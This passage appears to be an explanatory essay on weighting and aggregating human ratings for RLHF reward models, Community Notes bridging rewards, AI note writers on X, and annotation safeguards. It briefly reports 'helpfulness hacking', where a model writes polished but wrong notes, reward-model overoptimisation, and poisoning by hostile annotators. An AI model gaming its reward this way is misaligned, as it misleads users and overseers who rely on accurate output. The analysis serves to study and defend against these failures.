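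If every pair had one right answer and errors were independent, the best weight for a vote would be the log-odds of the rater's accuracy, ln(e / (1 − e)). This weight is 2.20 for a score of 0.9 and 0.41 for a score of 0.6. The three minority raters would then have 7% of the total weight instead of 30%, and a single majority rater would outweigh all three combined.

Log-odds weighting also makes the minority lose some disputes it would have won with equal weights. Suppose seven majority raters split 4 to 3 on a pair, and three minority raters join the smaller side. That side wins 6 to 4 with equal weights but loses 8.8 to 7.8 with log-odds weights.

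The weights also make a reward model exaggerate how much people agree. On pairs where the two groups disagree, the fitted probability of the majority's choice rises from 70% to 93%, and the gap in reward rises from 0.85 to 2.5. The effective number of raters falls only from 10 to 8.0, so checking it would give little warning of the problem.

Some methods go further and reverse people's choices. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues, 2026) gives each rater a trust value that can turn negative, so that a saboteur who always picks the worse option provides useful information. In simulations, this found the right direction in about 99% of cases where most raters were reliable. But early in training, the direction depends on which side is more numerous. The method can't distinguish a minority that disagrees with the majority on most pairs from a group of saboteurs, so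 it would reverse the minority's votes. The tests used simulated control tasks, where a true reward exists, so this problem couldn't arise.

Low weights can remove errors or opinions, depending on the question. When there is a right answer, a score of 0.6 means the rater is often wrong, but on questions of tone it may only mean the rater has unusual taste. A developer could measure raters' accuracy on checkable questions and use the resulting weights only for similar questions. Even then, a rater who is poor at checking code may have good reasons for preferring a gentler explanation of it.

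Goyal and colleagues designed quality-sensitive weights for Community Notes that reduce this problem by first accounting for viewpoint, but these weights need many ratings per person.

*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) instead proposes weighting raters by whether they give the same answer when a question is repeated later, reworded, or shown with its two options swapped. The three people who like detail would keep their weight, because their preference is stable. But so would someone who always picks the longer answer without reading it, so the method works best alongside some questions with checkable answers.

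### Keeping the disagreement

All these weighting methods still produce one score per answer. A developer can instead fit a separate reward model for each group of raters. The case for this is strongest when raters disagree over personal taste. If 70% of users want brief answers and 30% want detailed ones, a single model that always gives brief answers disappoints 30% of them, while two models can satisfy both groups.

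Training a separate model for each group takes more data. Splitting 10,000 comparisons equally among ten groups leaves 1,000 each, which roughly triples the random error in each group's scores. A developer can reduce this error by fitting one shared model with a small adjustment for each group. Hostile raters can also capture a small group more easily, since ten of them are 1% of a pool of 1,000 but 20% of a group of 50. Separate models don't help when one decision must apply to everyone, such as whether an AI should explain how to make a weapon.

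For shared decisions, a developer can choose the AI that does best for the worst-off group, as MaxMin-RLHF does. If 90% of users belong to one group and 10% to another, the developer would compare AIs by how well each serves whichever group it serves worse, regardless of that group's size.

| Answer | Reward for the 90% | Reward for the 10% | Average | Worst-off group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 1 | 9.1 | 1 |
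| B | 8 | 6 | 7.8 | 6 |
| C | 4 | 4.5 | 4.05 | 4 |

Averaging selects A, which is nearly useless to the smaller group. MaxMin selects B, and the larger group loses fairly little. This is the strongest argument for MaxMin, particularly if the smaller group depends on the system for something important. But MaxMin would also select an answer that gave the larger group 6.2 and the smaller group 6.1 over B, although the larger group would lose 1.8 and the smaller would gain only 0.1.

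The rule also requires comparing rewards between groups, which can't be done with preference data. In the Bradley-Terry model, adding 5 to all of one group's scores leaves every predicted choice unchanged but can change which group counts as worst off. The developer has to choose a common starting point, such as each group's reward from the current model, and that choice can decide the outcome. Groups also have a reason to exaggerate how badly off they are, and Kleine Buening and colleagues' results show that raters can manipulate the rule.

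A third approach is to have the reward model predict the spread of opinions as well as their average. If all raters give one answer 5 out of 10, and half give another answer 10 while the other half give it 0, both answers average 5. A developer who knows the spread can tell the two apart, then avoid the divisive answer or train the AI to ask what the user wants. This works even if nobody has sorted the raters into groups.

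However, with only one judgment per person, the developer can't tell where the spread comes from. A 70–30 split could mean that everyone chooses A 70% of the time, or that 70% of people always choose A and 30% always choose B. If the developer asks everyone again, 58% will repeat their choice in the first case and 100% in the second. Few datasets include repeated judgments.

Penalising spread can also let a small group block an answer that most raters prefer. If 95% of raters give an answer 10 and 5% give it 0, the average is 9.5 and the standard deviation is 2.2. A developer who subtracts the standard deviation from the average gets 7.3, so the answer loses to one that everyone rates 8. That may be right if the 5% have spotted a danger, but wrong if they just dislike the topic.

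MaxMin and spread penalties need a different test from the ones on MultiPref, because an average win rate from one AI judge can't show whether a minority is better served. A fair test would use people who hadn't supplied the training data and report results for each group separately.

### Training on agreement between opposed raters

Community Notes offers another way to keep disagreement, by rewarding answers that opposed raters both support. Li, De and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, propose using its ratings to train language models that write notes. They call this reinforcement learning from community feedback. (The same name appears in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) for a different method, which learns from citations.)

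Under the proposal, a reward model predicts how several kinds of rater would rate a draft note. The developer then feeds these predicted ratings into the Community Notes formula and uses the resulting expected note intercept as the reward.

| Draft | Predicted rating, larger side | Predicted rating, smaller side | Ordinary average | Average of the two sides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.78 | 0.60 |
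| Y | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

Training on the ordinary average would push the model towards drafts like X, while training on agreement would push it towards Y. Predicting each side's ratings also shows a developer who is likely to object to a draft.

The reward depends on what people like, which may not be what is true. Li and colleagues warn of "helpfulness hacking", in which a model learns to write polished, neutral-sounding notes that are wrong. They also expect a model that only maximises the predicted score to settle on a safe, bland style. They suggest also rewarding notes for a new style or line of research, but this could bring back the divisive notes that bridging is meant to filter out.

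Errors in the predictor make both problems worse. If its random error is 0.1 and a writer picks the best-scoring of three equally good drafts, the winner's score will be about 0.08 too high on average. With 100 drafts, it will be about 0.25 too high, a large error given that X shows notes that score 0.40. Training a model against the predictor searches through far more drafts and finds whatever the predictor overrates.

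On X, people still rate each note before the public sees it, so a note that scores well only because the predictor is wrong should fail. A chatbot trained this way would have no such check on its answers. To test it, its developer would need new ratings from opposed groups and would have to keep them out of training until after the test.

### The record of AI note writers

X began admitting AI writers to Community Notes in September 2025, and later trained one on Community Notes data. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, describe this Community Writer, which X's Community Notes team runs. It uses two versions of Grok, one with extra training on that data to improve its research, judgment and presentation. This training follows the general idea of learning from the community's feedback, though such training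 needn't involve predicting how different raters would respond.

For each post, the Community Writer samples up to three drafts from each model, and a separate classifier picks the one most likely to succeed. Other programs reject weak drafts before submission. After submission, the system tracks the ratings and deletes notes that seem unlikely to be shown.

In June 2026, the Community Writer proposed 41% of all notes and wrote 52% of those that X showed, while using 22% of the ratings. It produced nearly four times as many displayed notes per rating as all other writers combined. Some of this efficiency comes from choosing promising posts and deleting failures early rather than from writing better notes.

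Other studies compare AI and human notes more directly, and their results seem to conflict. R Street Institute examined 31,464 notes by 24 AI accounts up to March 2026. X showed 18.0% of them, compared with 8.9% of human notes. About 18% of the human notes argued that a post wasn't misleading. AI accounts can't write such notes, and X doesn't intend to display them. Excluding these notes would raise the human figure to at most 10.8%, which is still below the AI figure.

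Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, ran their own AI writer for three months and compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same posts. X showed a smaller share of the AI notes (13.1%) than of the human notes (18.0%). But AI writers can see a post only after enough users have flagged it, so their notes tended to arrive later and had a median of 22 ratings, compared with 51 for human notes. When they used only ratings from people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes scored slightly higher than the human notes, at 0.21 compared with 0.18.

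The comparison of notes on the same posts is the better guide to writing quality because it removes the advantage of picking easy topics. In this comparison, neutral and left-leaning raters scored AI notes about 0.10 higher than human ones on a scale from 0 to 1, but right-leaning raters scored them only about 0.01 higher. Raters could see which notes came from an AI, so some of the difference may reflect their feelings about AI.

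Li and Bakker's raters found the AI notes less biased and better sourced. Raters in R Street Institute's data praised the neutral tone of AI notes, and their most common complaint was that a note wasn't needed. This doesn't show that the notes are bland, but X's rules push AI writers towards notes that raters will easily agree on. An AI writer may publish 50 notes a day if 10% of its notes succeed, and 500 if 20% do. The simplest way to raise the success rate is to avoid posts on which raters will deadlock, such as the ones about the Los Angeles election.

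The Community Writer also makes note writing more concentrated. If it produces 52% of the displayed notes, the effective number of writers is at most 3.7, however many people write the rest. Human raters still choose among the notes, but only from those that have been written.

### Safeguards that leave the weights alone

A developer who controls the annotation process can prevent some problems without deciding whose judgment is better. Assigning pairs at random is the simplest protection against a targeted attack. Suppose 10 of 1,000 annotators are hostile and five people judge each pair. If the hostile annotators can choose what to rate, three of them can decide the vote on any pair. Under random assignment, they would have a majority on only about one pair in 140,000. If 200 were hostile, they would control about 6% of pairs, so random assignment can't replace careful recruitment. It also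 protects less well on specialist questions, because fewer people are qualified to judge them.

Caps limit how much data any one person can supply. Suppose 20 annotators each provide 400 comparisons and 2,000 others provide one each, which is roughly as concentrated as Anthropic's early data. A cap of 100 per person would raise the effective number of raters from 31 to 79. Applying the cap after collection would discard 60% of the data, so it's better to set it beforehand and recruit more people. Caps also need to apply within each subject, because the hostile user in *LLM Hypnosis* did damage with a small share of the whole dataset.

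Hiding ratings until everyone has answered prevents the herding that Muchnik and colleagues measured, but annotators can still share answers privately. To catch copied labels, a developer can give several annotators the same pairs and look for shared mistakes. Suppose two people each judge 50 pairs with known answers and are wrong 20% of the time. If they work independently, they should share about two mistakes. If one copies the other, or both paste the questions into the same language model, they will share about ten. Honest annotators can share mistakes too, perhaps because of misleading instructions, so a high count justifies investigation but doesn't prove cheating.

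Audits check a sample of finished work. *Play Favorites* (2025), a study of bias in AI judges, removed annotators who repeatedly failed attention checks and had other people redo their work. Annotators in the final dataset passed over 97% of the checks, but because those who failed repeatedly had been removed, this figure doesn't show how much the removals improved the other ratings.

The same study has a useful way of allowing for honest disagreement. Three experts rated each audited item. An annotator's rating counted as accurate if it fell anywhere from the experts' lowest rating to their highest, and as an error if it fell outside that range.

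Audits of taste need large samples. Anthropic's researchers agreed with their crowdworkers only about 13 percentage points more often than chance. An audit of 30 comparisons has a standard error of about 9 points, which falls to about 3.5 points with 200 comparisons. A developer with a smaller budget would learn more by auditing checkable claims, such as whether the annotator noticed that a cited source doesn't exist.
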